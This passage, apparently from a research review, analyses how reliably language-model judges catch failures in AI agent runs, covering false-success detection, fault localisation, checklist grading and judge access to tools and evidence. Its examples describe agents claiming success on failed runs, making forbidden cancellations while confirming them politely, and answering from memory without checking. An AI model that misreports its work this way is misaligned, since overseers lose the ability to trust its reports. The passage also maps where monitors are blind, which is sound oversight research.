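Advani also reports that when each method flags the 10% of runs it rates most suspect, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. Flagging 10% of the runs in the judge's set can find at most 22% of the false successes there, so even a perfect judge would have scored far below the classifier.

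The classifier could still help choose which runs people should review. Half of the runs it flagged at that setting were false successes, about seven times the base rate. The 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful, because there the classifier predicts whether an agent that failed recorded "success" or "fail", and an operator can read that field directly.

### Judges of phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Their dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents operating Android phones, on 289 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Two to four graduate students labelled each run a success or a failure. The students agreed in 88.4% of pairs and settled their differences by discussion. 47.2% of the runs were failures according to the final labels.

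Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models, and the 30 resulting judges matched between 76.4% and 90.9% of the labels. The best one was also one of the simplest. Gemini 3 Flash read the instruction, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, and it caught 85% of failures while rejecting only 4% of successes. Other judges made very different mistakes:

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
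|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 48 screenshots | 85% | 4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AgentRewardBench method | 87% | 13% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all screenshots | 60% | 2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, final screen only | 93% | 38% | 76.4% |

(The first two columns are conversions, because the paper counts a successful run as the positive case.)

Judges wrongly passed some runs that only looked successful. In one run, the agent typed a note but never saved it, and judges passed the run because they could see the text in the editor. In another, the user wanted the nearest parking lot, and judges accepted one without checking that it was the nearest.

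Wang and colleagues also trained a phone agent with different sources of reward. The agent reached 54.6% success on a set of easy tasks when a rule-based program supplied the reward, and between 39.9% and 45.4% when one of three language-model judges did. Among the judges, the most accurate one produced the best agent. The gap between the program and the judges is probably overstated, because the same program also scored the trained agents.

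### Judges that know what the user wanted

Ma and colleagues validated the MM-ToolSandBox judge, which matched the experts on 86 of 100 runs, but it had detailed evidence to work from. Its prompt contained the completion criteria, the tool results and a list of the actual changes to the database, with instructions to trust this material and ignore the agent's claims. The experts worked from the same material without seeing the judge's verdicts. Three other judges matched 80% to 87% of the experts' labels. GPT-5.4 rejected 41% of the correct runs, while Qwen 3.5 397B rejected only 7% but passed 18% of the failed runs.

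The highest agreement comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that act for a fictional user in a simulated iPhone. The user's requests leave out details that the agent has to infer from past activity or ask about. In one task, the user asks for a table at a Japanese restaurant the next night. The user wants it for three people at 7:30 p.m. but will only say so if asked. The agent books a table for two at 7 p.m. without asking.

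The booking looks like a success to anyone who doesn't know what the user wanted. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, receives the user's profile, the hidden details and a checklist for the task, so it only has to compare them with the booking. On 100 runs, its verdicts matched the human labels 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94.

The judge was slightly less accurate on individual checklist items, matching 95.7% of the labels. With about five items per task, this implies roughly 21 disagreements over the 100 runs, yet only three runs got a different overall verdict. A run fails if any item fails, so a disagreement about one item often doesn't change the verdict. Only one person labelled each run, so it's unclear how often two people would have agreed.

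These results are good evidence that the judge can score the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it could monitor a live service, where nobody could give the judge a party size that the customer never mentioned.

### Comparing the studies

To make comparison easier, the last row of this table converts the pass-or-fail results of the three favourable studies to AUROC (here, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct runs passed). The table omits AppWorld because none of those runs succeeded.

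| | Advani, tau2-bench | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Ning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria supplied | None, except in one test | Task instruction only | Completion criteria | Checklist and hidden details |
| Evidence of the final state | Tool results | Screenshots or screen text | Tool results and database changes | Screenshots |
| Share of failures | About 47% | 47% | 56% | Roughly 35–65% |
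| Who labelled | End-state check and text patterns | 2–4 students per run | Three experts per run | One person per run |
| Runs sampled | True and false successes only | All kinds of failure, four agents | Random, 20 from each of five agents | 100 runs, selection not described |
| AUROC or equivalent | 0.46–0.64 | 0.77–0.91 | 0.78–0.88 | About 0.97 |

(Ning and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 runs failed, but 97% agreement would not give a kappa of 0.94 if the share were far outside this range.)

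The share of failures is similar in all four studies, so it can't explain the gap. Nor does the choice of metric, since the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.96 when Wang and colleagues scored each run by how many of the six methods passed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on Advani's runs, 0.85 in the study by Ma and colleagues, and between 0.79 and 0.87 on the phone runs. Because the same model's scores varied this much, most of the gap must come from the runs, the prompts or the labels.

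Some of the gap arises because the studies included different failures. Advani left out failures that the agent admitted, which are easier for judges. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, adding these failures back in their usual proportion would raise Sonnet's AUROC to perhaps 0.7 or 0.8. This crude estimate suggests that the choice of failures explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

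The remaining failures may also be harder to spot because stronger agents made them. The agents in the tau2-bench data succeeded on 82% of runs. In the phone study, the strongest agent used GPT-5-mini, and the simple method with GPT-5-mini as the judge passed 37.5% of that agent's failures but only 10.7% of the other agents' failures. Bias towards its own model may explain some of the gap, but judges built on the other four models also passed more of the strongest agent's failures, by about 16 percentage points.

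I think the most important difference is whether the judge can tell what the correct result is. An instruction to a phone agent, such as one to create a folder with a given name, usually contains everything the judge needs. On tau2-bench, the correct result often depends on the policy and may be the opposite of what the customer requests. Im's judges also did poorly on this benchmark, and even GPT-5.6 Sol reached only about 0.74 on this scale, though the sample over-represents disputed runs.

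The iPrefBench results support this explanation. Agents in that benchmark often carry out the requested action with the wrong details, so many failed runs look finished. The judge still recognises nearly all of these failures when it has the correct details.

The main evidence against it is Advani's test, in which giving the judges the task specification barely helped, even though it should have given them the correct result. The test used only three judges, none of them recent, and they were still asked about the user's task. The classifiers read tool results cut to 300 characters, and if the judges did too, they may have missed facts they needed. Any wrong labels would also have limited how much extra information could help.

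The source of the labels may widen the gap further. In the two studies with the most detailed criteria, people and judges applied the same ones, so a mistake in them would lead both to the same wrong answer, which would count as agreement. In Advani's study, a judge that was right about a flawed task would lose points. None of the four studies measured the size of this effect.

Some of these explanations would be easy to test. Advani's judges have already scored 105 admitted failures, so anyone with the scores could calculate the AUROC for both kinds of failure together. Researchers could also give the judges the same runs again with the policy and ask whether the agent handled the case correctly. Ma et al. and Ning et al. could report separate detection rates for failures in which the agent claimed success, which would show directly whether their judges are better at catching them.

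## Finding the faulty step and grading against a checklist

A verdict of "fail" doesn't show a developer where the run went wrong, so researchers have tested judges on two more detailed tasks. In step localisation, the judge names the step that caused the failure. In checklist grading, it grades each item of a rubric, which is a list of requirements that can be checked separately, such as "the report gives a source for every figure".

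Localisation is harder than detection, which only requires the judge to flag the faulty run. Suppose an airline agent handles a cancellation request in five steps:

1. It confirms the customer's identity.
2. It looks up the booking, which is three days old, in economy class and uninsured.
3. It tells the customer that the booking is eligible for cancellation.
4. It calls `cancel_reservation`.
5. It confirms the cancellation to the customer.

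The reference label is step 3, where the agent misapplied the policy. A judge that picks step 4 has detected the fault but gets no credit for this run on exact-step localisation, which is the share of runs in which the judge picks the labelled step. Some studies also count near misses, and step 4 would count as correct with a tolerance of one step.

People could reasonably disagree about this run too. The agent could still have refused after step 3, so no harm was done until step 4. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the step to be found both as the first "unrecoverable" failure, which suggests step 4, and as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, which suggests step 3. *DeFA* (2026), a method for locating faults, tests whether a correct action at a given step, with the run continuing from there, would have led to success. Both steps pass this test,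 so the judge then has to decide which one explains the failure more directly.

### Locating the fault in failed runs

Barke and colleagues collected 170 failed runs. In each run, annotators marked every failure and then picked the critical one. In 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, they marked 295 failures, and 68% of those runs had at least two. A judge looking for the critical failure therefore often has to choose among several real ones.

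To help it, AgentRx derives checks from the tool schemas, the policy (if there is one) and the run itself, and gives the judge a list of the violations it finds. The table shows exact-step accuracy with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Source of the failed runs | Median length | Judge alone | Best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench retail (39 runs) | 36 steps | 30% | 43% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 33 steps | 33% | 36% |
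| Mixed sources (45) | 10 steps | 52% | 62% |
| Flash, cloud incidents (42) | 3 steps | 80% | 83% |

The figures in the last column are slightly inflated, because each is the best result from several settings tried on the same runs. The Flash figures are high partly because a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time.

Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* often disagreed about which step was at fault. Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 between annotators, but apparently for the type of failure rather than the step. Wrong answers also often identify a consequence of the labelled fault. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the run much later. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes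 the same pattern with GPT-5.1, which often picked a later checking or submission step in the same chain of errors. A developer could probably still trace such an answer back to the cause.

In runs with several agents, identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the faulty step, since one agent may act many times. *FALAT* (2026) identified the right agent in 73.0% of a set of hand-crafted runs but the exact step in only 29.1%.

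Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* that their evaluator, LiteTrajEval, locates failures better than AgentRx at about a sixth of the cost. LiteTrajEval marks suspicious steps with simple rules, shortens the run to 50,000 characters and calls the judge once. They tested it on 44 Magentic-One runs and 29 tau-bench retail runs from the AgentRx data. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, it flagged 98% of the Magentic-One runs and 90% of the tau-bench runs. In the flagged runs, it named a step within one step of the annotated failure 66% of the time for Magentic-One and 79% for tau-bench, compared with 40% and 52% for a low-cost version of AgentRx.

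This scoring favours an evaluator that names many steps, because extra steps don't lower its score. An evaluator that named every step would score 100%. In one run, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose, and the agent cancels the entire order at step 33. LiteTrajEval names steps 31, 33 and 35. AgentRx names only step 11, where the agent wrote to the customer and called a function in the same message, the trivial violation that also dominated AgentPex's flags. LiteTrajEval's answer is clearly more useful here. However, Phan and colleagues don't report how many of the named steps were wrong.

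Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. On Aegis, a benchmark in which the judge names the set of faulty agents, GPT-4.1 scores 50.0 on micro-F1, which gives partial credit, and blaming every agent scores 49.2. When only the exact set counts, GPT-4.1 is right in 20.7% of conversations and blaming every agent is right in 1.5%.

### Test sets with no correct runs

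All 170 AgentRx runs failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a judge would flag a correct run. Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs a day, of which 50 are faulty. A judge that catches 98% of the faults would also raise about 48 false alarms a day if it flags 5% of correct runs, or 475 if it flags 50%. The AgentRx data are compatible with both rates.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their detection rate measures only recall on failures. They have also deployed LiteTrajEval on an agent that investigates cloud incidents and completes hundreds of runs per day. They found the flagged steps plausible on manual inspection, but they have no labels for these runs, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown. Localisation benchmarks are often built entirely from failures. *CatchBench* (2026) lists other examples, including one with 200 runs and another with 204.

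A similar gap affects the results on *TRAIL* (2025), a dataset of agent runs in which experts marked individual errors. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among specialised judges, each looking for one kind of problem, such as a badly formed tool call or a departure from the plan. All the judges use Claude Sonnet 4. On 59 test runs with 281 marked errors, they together caught 267 errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). TRAIL's single judge caught 154 and located 138.

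A judge can be much better at detecting errors than at locating them. The judge for tool calls caught 97% of the errors assigned to it but located only 41% of them.

Jia and colleagues also report precision, which normally reflects false alarms, but they seem to have calculated it over the 281 marked errors alone. The tool-call judge caught 124 of its own 128 errors and, by implication, 17 that belonged to other judges, and 124 out of 141 matches the published precision of 88%. Calculated this way, precision would not fall if the judge also criticised correct steps. Using several judges gives more chances to catch a marked error, so the 95% may have come with many unnecessary flags. Three annotators also decided afterwards whether each judge's comments matched a marked error, and they may have been generous.

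### OSWorld-Pro and labels at every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling every step, good or bad. (This is a different group from the one behind MobileJudgeBench.) The benchmark has 305 tasks on Linux desktops, such as building a spreadsheet and then using it to make a report and slides. Each task has 9.2 subgoals on average, which an agent must complete in order.

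For each step of a run, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A subgoal is infeasible if, for instance, it requires a menu option that doesn't exist. Runs averaged 55 steps, and annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. A reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's work.

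Wang and colleagues score the judges with macro-F1. For one answer, such as "infeasible", let TP be the steps where judge and label both give that answer, FP the steps where only the judge does, and FN the steps where only the label does. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro-F1 averages this score over the possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. People marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible. A judge that always answered "feasible" would match 84.7% of labels, but its macro-F1 would be about 46 because it would score zero on "infeasible".

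The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. It received the whole run in one request, including every screenshot.

| Label | Judge, macro-F1 | People, macro-F1 | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal pursued | 97.0 | 98.4 | 0.987 |
| Feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 | 0.847 |
| Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 | 0.869 |
| Complete | 94.3 | 97.6 | 0.940 |

The judge can follow what an agent is trying to do and tell when it has finished, but it is poor at recognising that something can't be done. It marked only 5.1% of steps as infeasible, which, together with the macro-F1, implies that it found roughly a fifth of the infeasible ones. More reasoning made it worse at judging feasibility. With reasoning turned off, it scored 67.5 on feasibility, although its completion score fell to 67.8.

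Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective, since a menu option that seems missing might be in a submenu. That may be part of the reason, but two people working independently agreed with each other far more than the judge agreed with the labels.

The scores in the lower rows are also conditional. The judge is scored on each label only at steps where it got the previous label right, so the 94.3 for completion excludes steps it had already mislabeled. The benchmark's main score depends on completion and takes feasibility from the human labels, so it doesn't rely on the judge where it is weakest. But Wang and colleagues also compare how often agents' clicks and keystrokes make progress, and those comparisons rely on the judge's much weaker progress labels.

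### RuVerBench and single checklist items

Checklist items usually concern a whole output rather than one step. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 items, each paired with an output and a human label for whether the output satisfies it. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and 843 concern coding runs of about 49,000 tokens. Two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808), and the researchers then settled the differences.

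In one condensed example, a coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but explains that a strict rule forbids sharing it. The checklist item is whether the agent avoided revealing its instructions, and the judge answers "yes" because the key stayed secret.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of satisfied items the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied items it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

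| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are about as accurate as the people who made the labels. If anything, this comparison favours people, because any mistake that both groups made became the reference label. But Peng and colleagues removed items that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, so the results show how judges perform with a well-written checklist. An operator's own checklist may well contain worse items.

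The prompt made a large difference in coding. Telling the judge to require that each criterion be explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5 27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. These two are on average, but the same instruction lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models in this test, by 9.2 points. A strict prompt may correct a lenient judge but make a well-balanced one too harsh. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items, so differences of a few points mean little.

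Checking several checklist items in one call saves money, since the judge reads the run only once. Doing so reduced accuracy only slightly for research reports, but on coding runs every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer helped a little, mostly within the first three to five votes. If the errors in each vote were independent, a judge that was right 90% of the time would reach 97% with three votes and 99% with five. The actual gains levelled off because the judge repeats many of its mistakes.

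A panel of different models might do better. On average, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% for research and 21% for coding. That is still more than expected by chance. If overlap means the errors both judges made as a percentage of the errors either made, two independent judges that were each wrong on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found stronger evidence of shared mistakes. Three language-model judges reviewed 84 cases in which a specialised decision model was confidently wrong, and they repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. These cases were deliberately chosen, but they are the ones where an operator would most want a second opinion.

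### From items to a verdict on the run

Suppose a judge marks ten items per run and is right about each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right in about 60% of runs ($0.95^{10}$).

The judge would be right about more than 60% of runs if some of them were faulty. If a run must satisfy all ten items to pass, the judge would reject 40% of correct runs, because one mistake is enough to fail them. But it would rarely pass a faulty run. To pass a run with one unsatisfied item, it would have to wrongly accept that item (a 5% chance) and correctly accept the other nine (63%), which would happen about 3% of the time.

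The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a checklist judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Its balanced accuracy is also about 95%. On a checklist of ten independent items, a judge with those error rates would reject 1% of correct runs but pass 10% of runs with one unsatisfied item.

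But errors are rarely independent. A judge that is 95% accurate on each of ten items could grade as few as 50% of runs without a mistake, if no run contains more than one error, or as many as 95%, if the errors on every item fall in the same runs.

For the same average accuracy, a judge gets every item right in more runs when some runs are harder to judge than others. On a ten-item checklist, a judge that is right on 99% of items in half the runs and 91% in the other half gets every item right in about 65% of runs, compared with 60% if it were right on 95% of items in every run. Dependence between items can have the same effect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that one early error by the agent can make it lose points on several later items. Similarly, a judge that mistakes which booking the agent changed may misjudge every item about that booking.

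When errors concentrate in a few items, the share of runs graded entirely correctly falls. A judge that is always right on nine items and guesses on the tenth also averages 95%, but it gets all ten right in only half the runs. Concentrated errors are easier to fix, because someone can rewrite the bad items. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

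*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.60 between scores on five criteria. This isn't evidence that errors in the scores are correlated, because good reports may simply tend to be good in several ways.

Accuracy on checklist items can't replace a direct test of the judge's verdict on the whole run. On iPrefBench, most of the judge's item errors left the verdict on the run unchanged. On OSWorld-Pro, the judge was right about 94.1% of subgoals. If its errors were independent, with 9.2 subgoals per task, it would get every subgoal right in about 57% of tasks. The true share is probably higher, since the subgoals depend on each other and errors are likely to cluster.

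The main OSWorld-Pro score counts a task only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the judge is right about whether a task meets that standard, but they do report that its estimate of the share of completed subgoals is off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for people. Six of the agents they tested scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, so a modest number of wrong verdicts could change their order. Wang and colleagues already have human and judge labels for the same runs, so they could calculate the accuracy of the task verdicts without new annotation.

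## What the judge can see

Even with a clear question and good labels, a judge can't catch a fault that doesn't show in its input. Suppose two customers send an airline's agent the same request to cancel a booking. One booked this morning, so the policy allows the cancellation. The other booked three days ago, in economy and without insurance, so the policy forbids it. The agent cancels both bookings and writes the same reply. A judge that reads only the request and the reply gets the same text both times, so it can't tell the forbidden cancellation from the permitted one.

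### Runs that look identical

Let $v(r)$ be the part of run $r$ that the judge receives. Its verdict depends only on $v(r)$ and on the randomness in the model's output. If a faulty run $f$ and a correct run $c$ look the same to the judge, so that $v(f) = v(c)$, then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid f) = P(\text{flag} \mid c)$$

A better prompt, a larger model or a panel of judges can change this probability only for both runs at once. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) derives the same limit from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't recover information the signal doesn't carry.

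This puts a ceiling on the detection rate. Suppose a share $h$ of faulty runs are indistinguishable from correct ones. The judge flags those at its false-alarm rate $a$ and at best catches all the others, so

$$\text{detection rate} \le h\,a + (1 - h)$$

If 60% of faults are hidden and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the judge can catch at most 43% of faulty runs.

In practice, two inputs are rarely identical word for word. An agent that skipped a check may phrase its reply differently from one that ran it, or may make a claim implausible enough for the judge to detect. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much a missing input reduces the judge's accuracy.

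Kumar and colleagues measured how a judge's verdicts depend on what it can see, using written answers rather than agent runs. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include this information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

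They also asked three judges whether 1,100 claims were supported by a source document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Opus without the document did much worse than Gemini with it. However, most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues drew from their theory failed. The information argument puts an upper limit on a judge's accuracy, but it doesn't predict how close a judge will get to that limit.

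### Which faults each input reveals

The table starts with the least a judge could receive and adds one input at a time.

| Input | Faults that become visible | A fault that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | The reply ignores the request, contradicts itself or admits failure | A forbidden cancellation, politely confirmed |
| Messages and tool calls | Wrong function, actions nobody requested, values that contradict the customer's words | A refund call that returned an error |
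| Full tool results | Ignored errors, misreported data, values copied wrongly from a result | An action that only the policy rules out |
| Policy text | Forbidden actions and skipped steps | A violation that depends on a fact the agent never looked up |
| Final state | Unsaved changes, failed writes, side effects missing from the log | A false claim about something outside the system |
| Live access | Facts the agent never retrieved, claims that need an outside source | A wish the customer never expressed |

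Tool results help a judge only if they are complete. In the hidden-source test described earlier, cutting long results short made judges prefer a wrong value they could see over the correct one.

The judge can identify the forbidden cancellation from the policy and the tool results if the agent looked up the booking. If the agent didn't, the record of the run lacks the booking date, and the judge needs access to the database.

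The final state can't replace the record of the run either. When an agent skips a required check but the outcome is still correct, only the list of calls shows the omission.

A judge can also miss a fault that is visible in its input. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash full transcripts with every tool call, along with the source code of the benchmark's grading program. The model still missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When it was also given the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The grading program caught these violations by matching the arguments of the calls against fixed rules, so a few lines of code may catch more faults of this kind than giving the judge more input would.

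### The first judges with tools

A judge with tools can look for missing evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of judge to evaluate agents that write software. Its benchmark, DevAI, has 55 tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving images at a given resolution in a given folder. Three experts spent 58 hours checking the work of three coding agents and another 28.5 hours settling their disagreements.

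On the work of one agent, OpenHands, a judge without tools matched the experts' final verdicts on 60% of requirements, or 71% when it also had the record of the run. Rejecting every requirement would have matched 57%. A judge with tools matched about 90%, with or without the record.

The researchers then built up this judge one component at a time. It scored 65% when it could only answer questions about the requirements, 76% with a map of the project's files, 82% when it could read files, and 90% when it could find the files relevant to each requirement. Adding a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, because one mistake led to others.

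These results come from one kind of task and from agents built on GPT-4o, but they fit the information argument well, because the requirements were mostly about files and the judge improved as it gained access to those files.

Tools should help a judge less when the evidence is already in the prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) compared small judges on benchmarks of paired answers and found no consistent advantage for those that used tools or several cooperating models. On JudgeBench, the best judge of this kind scored 66.7%, and the best ordinary reasoning judge scored 67.7%. The judges used different underlying models, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of tools.

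### AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of access so far. It compares the same models with and without tools on 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs in three areas: web search, data systems (files and databases) and graphical interfaces (office documents).

For the data and office tasks, the researchers replay the run's recorded actions in a separate copy of the environment, where the judge can then open files, query the database or operate the office program. For search tasks, the judge browses the web to check the agent's claims.

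Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5 mini from 0.59 to 0.72 and that of DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.64 to 0.77, a gain of 0.13 for each. F1 here treats a successful run as the positive case. The other two columns are averages over the benchmark's seven subsets, converted from the published error rates:

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no tools | 63% | 42% | 0.59 |
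| GPT-5 mini, tools | 74% | 29% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | 62% | 33% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, tools | 66% | 15% | 0.77 |
| Passes everything | 0% | 0% | about 0.67 |

The last row shows that an F1 of 0.72 is modest. F1 does not count correctly rejected runs, so a judge that passed every run would score higher than both models do without tools, even though the models detect some faults.

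With the tools, GPT-5 mini passed fewer faulty runs and rejected fewer good ones, while DeepSeek mainly rejected fewer good ones. On the file tasks, DeepSeek could inspect every file but still passed about half of the faulty runs, the same as without tools. On one set of search tasks, the share of faulty runs it detected fell from 79% to 64%. An operator mainly worried about passing faulty runs would gain much less from these tools than the F1 scores suggest.

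Shi and colleagues conclude that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them. DeepSeek with tools did, but GPT-5 mini with tools did not beat Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 0.75 without them. A judge that reads the record of a run well can apparently find many of the faults in AJ-Bench's runs without tools.

Access lowered some judges' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on the file tasks, although this was the only decline in 12 comparisons across four additional models. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 0.61 to 0.51 on one set of search tasks when the researchers used a different tool-calling framework.

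More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 at low effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high, and DeepSeek scored the same with and without reasoning. Allowing DeepSeek more rounds of tool use helped, mostly when the initial limit was low. Some of these differences could be noise, since the subset of Word tasks has only 24 runs.

In 78% to 100% of its errors, depending on the subset, DeepSeek misread a tool's output or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one file task, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge confirmed this, considered whether every copy should have moved, and accepted the agent's reading as defensible. The reference label required every copy to move. The judge had all the facts it needed, and the disagreement was about what the instruction meant.

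### Checking what the agent saw

Live access can show whether a claim is true, but not whether the agent had any basis for making it. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, test this second question on 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed the facts an agent must see on screen to justify its answer. The benchmark then reports three rates:

- Task success is the share of tasks for which the answer appears to fulfil the request.
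- Evidence success also requires that every listed fact appeared on the agent's screen.
- Grounded success also requires that the evidence supports the answer's main claims.

In one task, a user with no technical background wants a beginner-level data analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent never leaves the home page, where a course card shows Google's certificate. It recommends that certificate and describes the curriculum in detail from memory. The recommendation is sensible, so it counts as a task success, but the agent never checked whether the course suits beginners.

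Such cases are common. On the English tasks, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash had a task success rate of 87%, an evidence success rate of 70% and a grounded success rate of 56%. The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks higher. The Claude agent scored higher than the GPT agent on task success (80% to 70%) but lower on grounded success (36% to 51%).

Grounded success is a strict standard, and an operator may not mind if an agent correctly recalls a stable fact. The standard matters more for prices and availability, which the agent can't know from training.

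The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, works only from screenshots saved during the run. Letting it revisit the site would be a mistake even if the page hadn't changed, because it might find evidence that the agent never saw.

On 126 runs, the judge assigned the same outcome as human annotators 91% of the time (kappa 0.864). They almost never disagreed about task success. Agreement was lowest, at 86%, on tasks that depend on images or icons, and the remaining disagreements had several causes:

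- The judge first converts each screenshot to text. For a furniture recommendation, this text left out the table's round top and slim legs, which were visible in the product photo. All three judge models that the researchers tried then failed to recognise a well-supported answer.
- An agent claimed that photos of a recreation area showed a child playing in the sand. The annotators found no support for this, but Qwen accepted it.
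- An agent reported no active storm warnings for Oklahoma City after using the site's search box. The annotator and one judge model accepted that as sufficient evidence, while Qwen and another model required the city's alerts page.

Three annotators also reviewed all 27 Gemini runs that Qwen had marked as successful but missing required evidence, and all three confirmed 25 of them. They reviewed no other runs in this check, so the check doesn't measure how often Qwen misses such runs.

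### When more information makes a verdict worse

Language-model judges can't reliably ignore irrelevant information. An additional input may therefore lower a judge's accuracy, even if it increases what the judge could in principle detect.

Nam and colleagues found that the form of the input had a large effect. The same judge, assessing the same runs, matched people's verdicts in 89% to 97% of cases when given extracted text, depending on the length of the run, and in 58% to 72% when given the screenshots themselves. The text contains less information, as the furniture example shows, but the judge made much better use of it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had to shrink the screenshots or split them into groups to fit them into the judge's input.

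Information can also mislead a judge when it looks like a standard to compare against. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for factual errors in news summaries. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the original article, and 70% when it also had a correct summary written by a person. Two good summaries select different facts, and the judge probably treated true sentences as errors when the reference summary didn't mention them. On questions with one right answer, adding a reference improved balanced accuracy by about five points.

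Agent runs are often more like the summaries than the questions, because more than one sequence of actions can be correct. Policy text can have a similar effect. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write but rejected most of the fully correct runs.

Irrelevant material did less damage. Placing the source among ten unrelated documents lowered a judge's detection rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. Keeping only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the detection rate, with slightly more false alarms. This suggests shortening a long run by keeping the parts most relevant to the claim or action under review, rather than cutting every tool result after a fixed number of characters. This approach would still need testing on agent runs, where the deciding fact may share no words with the claim.

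### The costs of live access

Inspecting an environment takes time. In the 2024 experiment, the judge with tools took 118 minutes to evaluate all the DevAI work, compared with 11 for the ordinary judge, although each cost roughly $30. That delay may be acceptable for a nightly audit, but probably not for a check before every tool call. A judge with tools can also miss evidence in long web pages. In AJ-Bench, the judge reads a summary of each page written by the same model, and that summary can omit a decisive detail, just as a truncated transcript can.

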